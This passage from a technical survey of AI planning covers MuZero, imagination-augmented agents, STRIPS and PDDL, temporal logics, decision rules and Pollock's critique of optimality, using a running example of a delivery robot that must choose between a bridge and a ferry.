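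AlphaZero needed the rules of the game to predict what each move would do. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, uses a learned model instead. It runs Monte Carlo tree search with this model in every state, then draws its move in proportion to the visit counts at the root. One part of the model turns what the program observes into an internal state, which is a list of numbers. Another takes an internal state and an action and predicts the next internal state and the reward. A third supplies move probabilities and values, as in AlphaZero.

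The internal states only need to support good predictions of rewards, values and moves, a property the survey *World Models* (2026) calls value equivalence. They don't have to contain enough information to redraw the board or the screen. DeepMind (2020) reported that MuZero set a new record on a benchmark of Atari video games while matching AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi.

### Imagination-augmented agents

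A learned model makes mistakes, and they accumulate over a long rollout. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) presents an alternative to relying on the predicted rewards. Its agent simulates one future for each available action, usually five steps long, and a neural network called the encoder condenses each rollout into a summary. The agent then chooses its action using all the summaries and the output of an ordinary network that takes only the current screen as input. Training determines what the encoder extracts, so it can learn to ignore the unreliable end of a rollout.

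Weber and colleagues tested the agent on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a wrong push may make the level unsolvable. The agent solved 85% of levels, while a standard agent without rollouts solved under 60% and a larger version of the standard agent solved 70%. Rollouts of 15 steps raised the agent's score above 90% but made it much slower. The shorter rollouts covered only a tenth of the roughly 50 moves an average level took, but they were long enough to reveal many of the pushes that would make a level unsolvable.

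When the experimenters gave the agent a deliberately poor world model, it did about as well as before. A comparison agent that only added up the predicted rewards and values of each rollout failed badly with the same model. The encoder also reduced the amount of simulation needed. The agent took about 1,400 imagined steps to solve 87% of levels, whereas Monte Carlo tree search with a perfect model needed roughly 25,000.

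This agent builds sequences, but it compares only one continuation for each opening action. If the rollout after a good push happens to continue badly, the agent has no other branch to show that the push was good. *Agents that imagine and plan* (Pascanu, Weber and colleagues, 2017) describes a companion design in which a "manager" decides whether to extend the current imagined sequence or start a new one.

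### Search with learned world models today

All these programs are several years old, but researchers still combine their techniques. *LaLa-World* (2026) distinguishes systems that search a tree, as MuZero does, from those that train a policy on imagined rollouts and those that sample whole action sequences and refine them. The last approach is common in recent work on controlling robots from camera images, where the planner tries to reach a state that matches a picture of the goal.

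The cross-entropy method is a standard way to refine action sequences. The planner draws a few hundred sequences at random, predicts where each leads, and keeps the best ones. It then draws the next batch from a distribution centred on those, and repeats. The method builds no tree, and the sequences in the final batch may resemble nothing in the first.

In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how far they could cut this search without losing performance. For each combination of planner and task, they compared smaller search budgets with the full one from the same starting positions. The budgets they chose ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the original. In Push-T, where the task is to push a T-shaped block into place, a planner called INTACT succeeded in 96% of development trials whether it scored 2,400 or 9,000 sequences per decision, although its paths differed between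 the two budgets.

On fresh trials, the smaller budgets mostly preserved success rates, but one planner's rate fell from 95% to 89%. On another task, Reacher, INTACT's success rate rose from 85% to 100% with only 3.3% of its budget. INTACT has a network that proposes actions directly, so its search may have started close to a good answer. Longer search may then have led it towards action sequences that looked good only because the world model was wrong about them. The experiment did not test this explanation.

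Tree search is now also used in robotics. *Q-Learning With World Models* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses separate branches for the planner's choices and for chance outcomes. At each state, a learned policy proposes N actions, and the world model predicts K possible next states for each action. With D levels, the full tree would have (N × K)ᴰ leaves, so the program keeps only the J highest-scoring paths at each level. It also keeps the tree shallow because the model's errors grow with depth.

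To score a state, the program averages an estimate from learned Q-values with one from the simulated future. The first doesn't depend on the simulation but may be inaccurate, while the second is affected by the model's errors. The policy and Q-values are trained only on the robot's real experience, so simulation errors don't enter their training targets. Dong and colleagues report better results than strong earlier methods on two sets of robot manipulation tasks, with less real experience.

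In this design, the search can only combine actions that the policy proposes. *In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (2026) restricts the search further. It samples a finite set of likely action sequences and their predicted outcomes in advance, stores them as a tree, and runs Monte Carlo tree search inside that tree. This keeps the search within the range where the learned model is reliable, but a good plan to which the model assigns a low probability may never enter the tree. The same limitation applies when the branches are text written by a language model.

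### When planning paid for a simulated prey

Building futures takes computation that a habit doesn't need. To find out where it helps, Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, compared the two in a simulated chase. On a grid of 15 by 15 squares, a prey tried to reach safety before a predator caught it. The predator was on average 1.5 times as fast as the prey, and it chased the prey 75% of the time and moved randomly otherwise.

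The planning prey used a form of Monte Carlo tree search that also kept track of where a hidden predator might be. It planned afresh before each move, simulating 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 states. The habit-based prey had a library of complete paths on which the planning prey had survived when simulating 5,000 states. It drew a path with a probability that depended on past success, then followed it to the end whatever the predator did.

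In open surroundings, where the prey could see between one and five squares ahead, extra planning helped more the further the prey could see. But habit did about as well as the strongest planner at every visual range. Successful prey nearly always ran along the edges, which they could do by following a stored path.

Mugan and MacIver then added obstacles to make 200 environments with ten levels of clutter, measured by entropy, which is highest when about half the squares are blocked. The prey could see any distance unless an obstacle blocked its view. At low entropy (0.0 to 0.3) and high entropy (0.7 to 0.9), survival again did not differ significantly between planning and habit. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the planning prey survived significantly more often. These grids mixed open patches with cover, somewhat like a savanna. The prey could hide, or lure the predator to one side of an obstacle and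 escape round the other, and the right move depended on where the predator had gone. When the experimenters limited vision to five squares or fewer in the environments with the most varied escape routes, planning's advantage over habit disappeared.

Even the strongest planner searched only part of the way to safety. With four directions available at each move, 5,000 states cover about six moves, but safety was at least fourteen moves away. A full search to that depth would involve about 268 million sequences.

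Mugan and MacIver suggest that the move from water to land, which let animals see much farther, may have favoured the evolution of planning. Their simulation is far from establishing this. Both animals knew the map perfectly, and the prey had an accurate model of the predator's behaviour. The habits were also unusually rigid. An animal that had learned a good response to each position of the predator could have changed direction halfway without simulating anything, so some of planning's advantage may come simply from responding to new information.

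In a further test, the prey followed habits in poorly connected parts of the grid and planned only when entering or crossing well-connected parts, where both animals had more possible routes. Its survival rate did not differ significantly from that of a prey that planned before every move.

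## Formal languages for describing possible futures

Every search described so far relied on a world model that predicts the state s′ = γ(s, a) after each action. For the delivery problem, an engineer could write γ as a table with one line for each pair of state and action, but such tables soon become too long. Describing a robot's situation with 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a door is locked or whether the robot has the key, gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states, and 40 facts give over a trillion.

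A compositional formalism, in which the meaning of a description follows from its parts and how they fit together, avoids the table. An engineer describes a state by listing its facts, and an action by naming only the facts that matter to it. One example is the rule that a robot with the key can unlock the door. With 20 facts, the robot has the key in half of all states, and the door is locked in half of those, so this one rule covers 262,144 transitions. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) gives the general figure of 2ⁿ⁻² transitions for a rule with one precondition and one effect, where n is the number of facts. Only 1,520 different rules of this form exist for 20 facts.

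The notation can also describe situations that never occur. The delivery problem uses four facts for the robot's position and one for the bridge, which makes 32 combinations. Only eight are possible, because the robot can be in only one place at a time, and the rules have to prevent the other 24.

### Actions as rules

*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) sets out the classic notation for rules that describe actions. The paper presents the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a then unfinished planner for robots that navigate and rearrange objects. Each action has a name, preconditions that must hold before the robot can take it, and effects. The effects consist of an "add list" of statements that become true and a "delete list" of statements that the planner can no longer rely on.

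A later notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), let competing planners read the same problems. Its first manual, *PDDL* (1998), describes the language as expressing the "physics" of a domain, meaning what the actions are and what they do, but not how to solve the problem. PDDL contains much more than STRIPS, but according to the guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, most planners support only the STRIPS part or a small extension of it.

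Two PDDL rules cover every move in the delivery problem:

```
(:action travel
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?from) (link ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?to) (not (at ?from))))

(:action cross-bridge
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (at bridge) (open bridge))
  :effect (and (at clinic) (not (at bridge))))
```

Names that start with a question mark are variables. The first rule covers five moves, one for each link on the map: depot to bridge, bridge to depot, depot to ferry, bridge to ferry, and ferry to clinic. Crossing the bridge has its own rule because it has an extra precondition.

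If s lists every fact that is true and the negation of every fact that is false, the prediction function becomes

γ(s, a) = (s \ N) ∪ E

where E is the set of effects of action a, and N contains the negation of each effect. The planner removes whatever the action makes false, adds whatever it makes true, and copies the rest.

With such rules, a planner can do the backward search described earlier by matching one action's preconditions to another's effects. If the robot is at the bridge and the bridge is closed, the planner can achieve (at clinic) by travelling from the ferry. This requires (at ferry), which is an effect of travelling from the bridge. The robot is already at the bridge, so the two journeys form a plan. The planner can find this plan without a rule stating that the riverside path is a way round a closed bridge.

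Nilsson and Fikes planned a similar strategy for STRIPS. The program would look for differences between the current state and the goal, choose an action that could remove one, and treat that action's preconditions as a new problem. They also let the planner apply an action before settling its details. For example, it could simulate travelling from the bridge to x, producing a family of possible next states, and choose x later.

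Planners must also track what an action leaves unchanged. An earlier system by Cordell Green expressed actions as logical axioms and needed further axioms for everything an action did not affect, such as the positions of other objects when the robot drives off. With 20 facts and ten actions that each change two of them, this requires 180 extra axioms, and the planner may have to apply them again after every simulated step. This difficulty is called the frame problem. In STRIPS, a fact stays as it was unless the action's rule changes it.

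That convention is simple, but it can leave outdated conclusions behind. If a planner has inferred that two boxes are next to each other from their positions, it must drop this conclusion when it moves one of them. STRIPS therefore had to record which basic facts each derived fact depended on.

Basic STRIPS also assumes that the planner knows the starting state and that every action has a definite result. Later versions of PDDL added durations, numerical quantities and preferences, and related languages added probabilities. The robot at the depot needs an extension of this kind because it doesn't yet know whether it can cross the bridge.

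### Conditional plans as trees and programs

The search in the previous section found a conditional plan that takes 27.5 minutes on average. As a decision tree, with the rejected choices left out, it looks like this:

```
Depot: drive to the bridge
 ├─ open (0.7): cross ........................ clinic after 20 minutes
 └─ closed (0.3): riverside path, then ferry .. clinic after 45 minutes
```

The same plan also fits into a short program:

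```
drive to the bridge
if the bridge is open:
    cross the bridge
else:
    take the riverside path
    take the ferry
```

The tree gives each possible course of events its own branch, which makes it easy to calculate averages. The program leaves out the probabilities and times, but it stays short when there are many things to find out. If a road has ten checkpoints, each with a detour that rejoins the road, the program needs only ten if-statements, while the tree has 1,024 endings.

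In standard decision theory, which Leonard Savage set out in 1954, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Later theorists treated the states as part of the problem's description. In *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), Blume, Easley and Halpern object that most interesting decisions don't come with a list of states. Someone deciding whether to buy shares, for example, has a few possible actions and some questions that might bear on them.

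In their theory, the objects of choice are therefore programs. The language has a finite set of primitive tests, which are yes-or-no questions about the world, and a finite set of primitive choices. If t is a test and a and b are choices, then "if t then a else b" is also a choice, so choices can be nested. The delivery plan becomes "if the bridge is open then a else b", where a is the route over the bridge and b is the route by bridge, riverside path and ferry. This basic language cannot put one action after another, so each route must count as a single primitive choice. The robot can carry out the program only because both routes begin with the drive to the bridge, where it learns whether the bridge is open.

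With n primitive tests, there are 2ⁿ combinations of answers, which Blume and colleagues call atoms. Each program amounts to a function from atoms to primitive choices. They prove that if someone's preferences among programs satisfy certain conditions, there are states with probabilities and outcomes with utilities such that the person prefers one program to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. In this theory, the states and outcomes are part of the decision maker's own picture of the problem, as the probabilities and utilities are.

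The central condition is called cancellation. Its simplest form is equivalent to requiring that every option is at least as good as itself and that, if a is at least as good as b and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c. The stronger version for programs also implies that a preference between two programs can't depend on what happens in circumstances where both do the same thing. If the robot prefers the riverside path to a return to the depot when the bridge is closed, it must keep this preference whatever its plan is for an open bridge. Forward search uses this kind of independence when it picks the best action at each decision point separately.

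Since the objects of choice are pieces of text, two descriptions of one event can count as different tests. Blume and colleagues illustrate this with a 1982 experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Only 18% preferred radiation when the experimenters gave survival figures, compared with 44% when they gave the same figures as deaths. In the theory, "68 of 100 are alive after a year" and "32 of 100 have died within a year" are separate tests unless the decision maker has an axiom that connects them. A planning program whose rules treat "open" and "closed" as unrelated facts may make the same mistake and evaluate two identical plans differently.

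Although the states may be constructed, Blume and colleagues assume that the vocabulary of tests and primitive choices comes with the problem. A decision maker who has no test for the bridge therefore cannot write a plan that depends on it.

### Possible, inevitable and guaranteed futures

Temporal logics are notations for making statements about how events unfold. In branching-time logic, such a statement can refer to some or all of the futures that branch out from a state. The symbol ∃ means "in some future", ∀ means "in every future" and ◇ means "eventually". Three statements about the robot at the depot are easy to confuse:

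| Statement | Formula | True at the depot? |
|---|---|---|
| Some future reaches the clinic | ∃◇ clinic | Yes |
| Every future reaches the clinic | ∀◇ clinic | No, because the robot could drive between depot and bridge forever |
| The robot has a strategy that guarantees reaching the clinic | ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩◇ clinic | Yes, by taking the ferry |

CTL, a common branching-time logic, can express the first two statements. The third needs alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* for systems that interact with surroundings they don't control.

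The first and third statements are both true here, but with a 30-minute deadline only the first remains true. Some future meets the deadline, because the bridge may be open. But the robot has no strategy that guarantees it, since the ferry takes 40 minutes and a closed bridge leads to a 45-minute trip. To express the deadline, the engineer can include the elapsed minutes in the state, so that "reaches the clinic within 30 minutes" becomes an ordinary fact.

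CTL cannot express the guarantee because its models show which states can follow which, but not what chooses between them. At a junction with one branch to the clinic and another to a dead end, arrival is guaranteed only if the robot, not chance, picks the branch. CTL models both cases with the same tree, so every CTL formula has the same truth value in both.

ATL treats the future as a game. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇ clinic is true if the players in group A can choose their moves so that the clinic is reached whatever the others do. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means the same as ∃ when A contains all the players, including the robot's surroundings, and the same as ∀ when A is empty.

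Alur and colleagues apply this to computer hardware in which several processors share memory. A CTL formula can express that a processor will always be able to read and write if the others cooperate. The ATL version requires that it can do so whatever the others do. The stronger property also holds when engineers combine components, because a component that can bring about a result regardless of its surroundings can still do so in a larger system. A result that is merely possible for the component alone may become impossible once other components are added.

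Checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to the size of the game and the length of the formula, as long as every player can observe the whole state. If players have only partial information, the problem is undecidable in general, meaning no program can answer it correctly in every case. The delivery robot has partial information because it cannot see the bridge from the depot. A program that didn't account for this might report that the robot can arrive in 20 minutes when the bridge is open and 40 when it is closed, by heading straight for whichever crossing works. The robot can't do this because it has to visit the bridge to find out whether it is open.

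ATL also has no probabilities. It can express that the ferry guarantees arrival within 40 minutes, but not that the bridge plan averages 27.5.

### From decision trees to possible worlds

Decision trees include probabilities, but they are poorly suited to recording what an agent believes, wants and has committed itself to, and BDI agents need all three. In the paper on deliberation mentioned earlier, Rao and Michael Georgeff represent these with sets of possible worlds. Each world is a tree in which each branch point is a choice for the agent. Different worlds, each with a probability, represent the agent's uncertainty about chance events.

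Their example is Phil, a politician with a safe seat in the US House of Representatives who is thinking of running for the Senate and can commission an opinion poll first. The poll may or may not favour the move, and he may win or lose the Senate race, which gives four belief worlds. The goal worlds contain only the paths he considers worth pursuing, so they leave out retirement, which appears in his belief worlds. The intention worlds are narrower still and contain only the paths he has committed to.

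The translation from a decision tree removes one chance event at a time:

1. Make a copy of the tree for each possible result of the event.
2. In each copy, remove the chance point and connect the action before it directly to what follows.
3. Weight the copy by the probability of that result, and repeat until only the agent's choices are left.

The delivery problem gives two worlds, one with an open bridge and a weight of 0.7, the other with a closed bridge and a weight of 0.3. The payoffs, in minutes, are attached to the paths. Rao and Georgeff warn that the copies must be based on chance states, such as "open", and not on individual chance points. If a tree mentions the bridge in two places, treating them as separate events could produce a world in which the bridge is open on one visit and closed on the next.

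The translation preserves the choices, probabilities and payoffs in the tree. Rao and Georgeff also state a theorem that if a plan is best in the tree under a decision rule, then the agent in the possible-worlds model intends to keep that plan available as an option. Whether the intention is conditional depends on the rule. When Phil maximises his expected payoff, he runs for the Senate if the poll is favourable and otherwise keeps his House seat. When he considers only the worst result of each choice, he keeps his House seat whatever the poll shows.

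A correct procedure for using these worlds must make the same choice in both until the robot has seen the bridge, because at the depot the robot doesn't know which world it is in. Choosing the best path separately in each world would send the delivery robot over the bridge in the first and directly to the ferry in the second, for an average of 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 = 26 minutes, which is faster than any real plan. Rao and Georgeff report that their procedure for possible worlds is equivalent to deliberation on the tree, but they leave its definition and the proof of equivalence to a separate technical report.

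### The cost of compact descriptions

A planning problem that can be described in a few rules may still take very long to solve. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a basic STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. A problem is in PSPACE if a program can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem's description. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, because every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into them. Computer scientists generally assume, though nobody has proved, that no fast method solves them all.

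A program can find out whether a plan exists using limited memory, even when the plan is very long. With 20 facts, a plan may need up to 1,048,575 steps without repeating a state. To check for a plan of that length, the program can try every state as the halfway point and check each half the same way. After 20 rounds of halving, it is down to single steps. At any moment it has to store only about one halfway point per round, but it may have to try over a million in each round, so the running time is enormous.

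Bylander showed that planning is among the hardest problems in PSPACE by translating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into STRIPS actions. Applying these actions simulates the machine's steps, so a plan exists exactly when the machine's computation succeeds. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions, all positive, and at most two effects.

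The exact difficulty of planning is still unknown when every action has one precondition and one effect. Edelkamp and colleagues studied how long the shortest plan for such a problem can be. With six facts and 64 states, it can be 39 actions long, and a computer took about two weeks to confirm that no problem of this size needs more. If this maximum length grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of facts, planning with these actions belongs to the easier class NP, which contains problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

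These results concern the worst case. Bylander also identified easier types of problem. Planning is fast if no action has preconditions, or if every action has only positive preconditions and a single effect. A slightly modified version of the blocks world, a standard test in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, belongs to the second type. The arm can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan can still be hard, even when it is easy to find a plan that works.

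The problem is hard because its description is compact. If someone wrote out all 1,048,576 states and the transitions between them, an ordinary route-finding program could search them in time roughly proportional to the size of that list. With 100 facts, however, the list would have about 10³⁰ states. The difficulty doesn't depend on how the planner works, and it remains even if a function such as a neural network, rather than a set of written rules, computes the result of each action.

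### Rules, learned models and prose

Planning systems can also describe futures with the lists of numbers inside a learned world model, or with ordinary sentences. The three have different strengths:

| | Symbolic rules | Learned numerical models | Ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombining parts | Rules apply to every combination of the facts they mention | May fail on new combinations of familiar parts | New combinations are easy to write, but their meaning may depend on context |
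| Checking a plan | A program can check each step | Someone has to run the model or try the plan | Someone has to interpret each step |
| Learning from data | Needs a suitable set of facts first | Can learn directly from images and actions | Models can learn from existing text |

Learned models are least reliable when familiar states and actions occur in new combinations. *AnyGoal* (2026) tests whether world models can still predict correctly in these cases. Across several environments and families of models, they consistently failed in some of them. For example, a model trained on Push-T, the block-pushing task mentioned earlier, performed poorly on Avoid-T, even though Avoid-T needs only two-dimensional movement and its states and actions were individually familiar from training. The travel rule above cannot fail in this way because it gives the same prediction for the riverside path whether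 the robot is on its way to the ferry or exploring the map.

Checking a symbolic plan is much easier than finding one. A program starts with the initial state, confirms that each action's preconditions hold, applies its effects and finally compares the result with the goal. The work grows with the length of the plan and not with the number of alternatives. A learned model can simulate a plan in much the same way, but its errors add up along the rollout, and nobody can inspect a list of preconditions to see where it went wrong. With prose, even the meaning of a step may be unclear. "If the bridge is shut, go round by the river" doesn't tell the robot whether to take the ferry or look for another bridge. But the sentence took no engineering to write, and it could mention a flood or a parade that no rule covers. (How well language models write PDDL plans is a separate matter, for the section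 on tests.)

A passing check shows only that the plan works according to the rules. If the riverside path has flooded and no rule covers floods, the program will approve a route the robot cannot follow.

Numerical models do best at learning from data. They can learn from recordings of a robot's camera and movements without anyone deciding beforehand which facts matter. But a model that predicts its own internal representation could make perfect predictions by giving every situation the same representation, which would be useless for planning. Designers prevent this with an extra constraint on the representations. *Representation World Model* (2026) argues that the assumptions behind this constraint may become too restrictive as the amount of data and the number of tasks grow. Its method trains the representation on the robot's actions as well.

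Some researchers combine rules or symbols with learned models. In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) argue that ordinary learned representations are tied to the task on which they were trained. Part of their world model's internal state consists of symbols, and the predicted reward depends only on this part. The rest can hold whatever the model needs to reconstruct its observations. An engineer can then define a new reward using the same symbols, and the system can adapt to it without further experience in the environment. Tamassia and colleagues report that their model generalised better than purely neural methods. The approach does not help with goals that the existing symbols cannot express.

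### Whether constructive deliberation needs explicit symbols

Explicit symbols help a planner construct its options, though they may not be the only way to do so. The planner needs parts that keep their meaning when they are moved, and symbolic rules have this property by design. The failures in *AnyGoal* suggest that learned models often lack it. Symbols also let a planner write a condition such as "if the bridge is open" into the plan itself, where a person can inspect it before the robot leaves.

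But several systems assemble sequences of actions without a symbolic description of the state. MuZero, described in the previous section, does so by tree search over learned internal states. *LaLa-World* lists others, including PlaNet, which refines action sequences with the cross-entropy method inside a learned representation, and TD-MPC, which plans a short way ahead and replans as it acts. These systems deliberate constructively, because they build the sequences they compare while solving the problem instead of choosing from a library of finished ones.

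MuZero chooses from a list of distinct moves, and someone who thinks symbols are necessary might reply that these moves are symbols. This is reasonable for board games, where a move has a name and can occur in many positions. It applies less well to a robot arm whose planner adjusts continuous motor commands, because the planner can combine commands at successive moments in endlessly many ways without naming any of them.

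A planner of this kind doesn't need an if-statement either, because it can drive to the bridge, observe that it is closed, and search again from there. But to choose well at the depot, it has to anticipate that it can change course later. If it compares only fixed sequences, the bridge routes look worse than they are. "Cross the bridge" fails 30% of the time, and "take the riverside path whatever happens" always takes 45 minutes, so a planner that must guarantee arrival will choose the 40-minute ferry. The planner has to represent somewhere that its later action can depend on what it finds, whether in a symbolic plan, a search tree or a learned estimate of the time left after reaching the bridge.

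Constructive deliberation therefore does not require explicit symbols. The planner needs parts that it can combine in new ways, and a new combination is useful as an option only if the world model predicts its results correctly. An engineer can assess symbolic rules by checking whether each one is true and whether they leave anything out, but has to test a learned model on combinations that were absent from its training data.

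## Comparing futures and settling on one

After a planner predicts where its options lead, it needs a rule for ranking them. The delivery robot now has three plans to compare, the two in its memory and the one it constructed by search.

| Plan | Average minutes | Worst case | Chance of arriving within 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed plan (bridge, or riverside path and ferry) | 27.5 | 45 | 1 |
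| Stored bridge plan (bridge, or back to the depot and ferry) | 32 | 60 | 0.7 |
| Ferry plan | 40 | 40 | 1 |

The constructed plan has the shortest average time, and the ferry plan has the shortest worst-case time. With a 50-minute deadline, these two plans tie and the stored bridge plan comes last, even though it has the second-best average. The ranking changes with the deadline. Only the ferry plan is certain to arrive within 42 minutes, but it always misses a 30-minute deadline, which both bridge plans meet 70% of the time.

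The average and the deadline rule are both forms of expected value. If U(O) is the value of an outcome O, the expected value of a plan A is

EV(A) = Σ U(O) · P(O | A)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. Counting each minute as −1 gives the average. Counting a delivery as 1 if it arrives in time and 0 otherwise gives the chance of meeting the deadline.

The worst-case rule ignores probabilities. At each chance point, the search uses the time for the slowest branch instead of the average, so the time remaining from the bridge is always set at 35 minutes. A robot following this rule would take the ferry even if the bridge were open on 999 days out of 1,000. It would lose 20 minutes on nearly every trip to avoid arriving five minutes later on the one day the bridge was closed. But if the clinic is waiting for a vaccine that spoils after 42 minutes, the plan with the best average time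 ruins 30% of deliveries.

Another rule that needs no probabilities is to choose the plan with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the time lost compared with the best plan for the actual state of the bridge. When the bridge is open, the ferry plan loses 20 minutes and the other two lose nothing. When it is closed, the stored bridge plan loses 20 minutes and the constructed plan loses five. The rule therefore selects the constructed plan.

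### Discarding dominated options

The robot can reject the stored bridge plan without choosing among these rules. The constructed plan dominates the stored one, meaning that it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. It takes the same 20 minutes when the bridge is open and 15 minutes less when it is closed, so this comparison does not depend on the probability of closure. The ferry plan remains an option because it is quicker than the constructed plan when the bridge is closed.

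*Pareto-Based Narrative Planning* (Siler, Fisher and Ware, 2025) uses dominance to decide what the characters in an interactive story might plausibly do. Each character assigns a number to every outcome. One action is "better" than another if it can lead to a higher number than any the other can. It is "safer" if it can rule out a lower number than any the other can. An action dominates another if it is better or safer and the other is neither. Characters take only undominated actions, and only those that could improve their situation or protect them from something worse.

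The model runs a training simulation in which the player is a police officer who has stopped a car. In one version, an armed passenger wants to hurt the driver. The passenger could attack at once and be arrested, or wait until the driver is home and avoid arrest. Waiting is no better at achieving the goal, but it is safer, so the passenger waits. Without the dominance rule, a passenger who foresaw any possible harm from the officer would attack at the start of the scene. Siler and colleagues wanted to prevent this because the course is meant to help officers avoid violence, and such scenes could teach them to expect it everywhere.

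Dominance is harder to apply when each character's best action depends on what the others do. The driver would prefer a warning and the officer would prefer to issue a citation, though either outcome would satisfy both. If each waits for the other to give way, the story stalls. The program therefore removes implausible actions one at a time and keeps compromises. A compromise benefits every character who must consent to it and is undominated for at least one of them. In this story, the driver hands over an ID, which leads to the citation.

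Six police officers tried the simulation, and all of them reached the best ending at least once. The study had no control group, so it can't establish whether the dominance rule made the characters more believable. The definitions also contain no probabilities, so in the delivery robot example, a bridge that opens once a year would count the same as one that is open most days.

Dominance also tends to leave several options. If 100 options have independent random scores, about five remain on average with two criteria and about 14 with three. Another method has to make the final choice. In the police simulation, a separate program chooses according to the lesson the officer is supposed to learn.

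### Returning several plans

Some planners return a set of good plans instead of one, for instance because the user's preferences are unknown or important facts are hidden. The highest-scoring plans are often small variations on one another, so a planner may also require the plans in the set to differ.

Benke, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse, Top-k, and Top-Quality Planning Over Simulators*, extract sets of good but different plans from a finished Monte Carlo search tree. At each step of a plan, they divide the value of the chosen branch by the value of the best branch, then multiply these ratios to score the plan. The best plan scores 1, and a plan that takes the best branch at every step except one, where it takes a branch with a value 10% lower, scores 0.9. The program goes through the plans from the highest score down and skips any that are too similar to those it has already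 accepted. In their experiment, at least half the locations on a new path had to be absent from each path already accepted.

In the experiment, drones had to deliver medical supplies across a battlefield. The planner had a map but not the enemy's location, and the enemy shot down any drone that passed close by. A set of up to five plans succeeded if at least one drone arrived. Over 2,000 randomly generated problems, the diverse sets succeeded 1.8 to 3.7 times as often as the single best plan when the risk was medium to high.

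Some of that advantage comes from sending more drones. It is fairer to compare the diverse sets with other sets of up to five plans, and they also did significantly better than the five highest-scoring plans. Five paths drawn at random from the tree did poorly, so spreading out the plans was not enough without some attention to quality.

Variety helps when two delivery robots leave the depot together and only the first arrival matters. If both follow the constructed plan, the first arrival still takes 27.5 minutes on average. If one follows it and the other takes the ferry, the first arrival takes 20 minutes when the bridge is open and 40 when it is closed, an average of 26. The second robot should therefore take the ferry, even though the ferry plan is the slowest of the three on average.

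### Pollock's objection to ranking plans by expected value

John Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that a planner can't rank plans directly by expected value, because plans differ in scope and affect one another. He accepts that a planner must often evaluate plans rather than single actions. For example, a truck that can safely carry one ton has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Carrying both metals at once may have the highest expected value of any single trip, despite the risk to the truck's springs. But making two trips may be better still, and a planner that compared only single trips would miss this.

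If a planner may adopt a plan only when no competing plan has a higher expected value, it can't adopt any plan, because almost any losing plan can be extended until it beats its rival. This rule seems to follow from extending decision theory from actions to plans. Pollock's counterexample is an office robot that has to deliver a document to one of two offices. Suppose delivery to office 1 is worth 10, delivery to office 2 is worth 8, and recharging the battery is worth 5. "Deliver to office 2, then recharge" is worth 13, which beats "deliver to office 1". "Deliver to office 1, then recharge" is worth 15, but adding another useful errand to the office 2 plan can beat that in turn.

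Banning plans that combine unrelated errands doesn't solve the problem, because the two trips with gold and silver are unrelated errands too. Pollock also considers comparing only universal plans, which specify what the agent will do for the rest of its existence and so can't be extended. He rejects this as unworkable because an agent that distinguished only 300 yes-or-no features of its situation would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰.

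His alternative uses a master plan, which combines all the plans the agent has adopted but not yet carried out. A proposed change C may add some plans and delete others. Its value is the difference it makes to the master plan M:

MEV(C, M) = EV(M Δ C) − EV(M)

where M Δ C is the master plan after the change. The agent makes the change if this difference is positive, and it keeps looking for further improvements. By default, it assumes that the value of a new plan simply adds to that of the old ones, then checks for conflicts, such as two plans that need the same battery charge. Pollock distinguishes this from satisficing, in which an agent accepts any plan above a fixed threshold and stops looking. His agent would replace a good plan as soon as it found a better one.

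A decision theorist can reply that the office example compares plans of unequal length. If the robot can recharge after either delivery, the fair comparison is 15 against 13, and office 1 is still better by two points. If the charger is next to office 2, that is a real advantage of going there, and the comparison should include it. The planner can do this without writing out a universal plan, by estimating the value of the best continuation from wherever each plan ends, as forward search does with V(s). Benke and colleagues' score works similarly, since it treats a shorter plan as if the best available actions followed it.

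This reply works well when the planner can estimate those continuations. One of Pollock's own examples supports it. A puzzle with 300 blocks, some of them greasy and hard to grip, has about 10¹⁸⁰ possible states, yet people quickly find the best plan without considering most of them. His rule also uses expected value to compare the whole master plan before and after a change. It differs from standard decision theory mainly because it doesn't require an optimal plan.

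That departure is reasonable for a robot exploring an unfamiliar planet, which will always have more to think about and must act on the best plan it has found so far. Any boundary around a robot's planning problem is also somewhat arbitrary. If the delivery robot also had to collect a parcel at the ferry, the ferry plan could do both jobs in one trip, and the best route for the delivery alone might no longer be part of the best overall plan. Pollock grants that direct comparison may work for a mail-delivery robot with a narrow task.

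His method has its own difficulty, because two changes that each make the master plan worse may improve it when made together. He lets the agent make several changes at once, but leaves open whether a program can find these interactions efficiently.

### Errors in the world model

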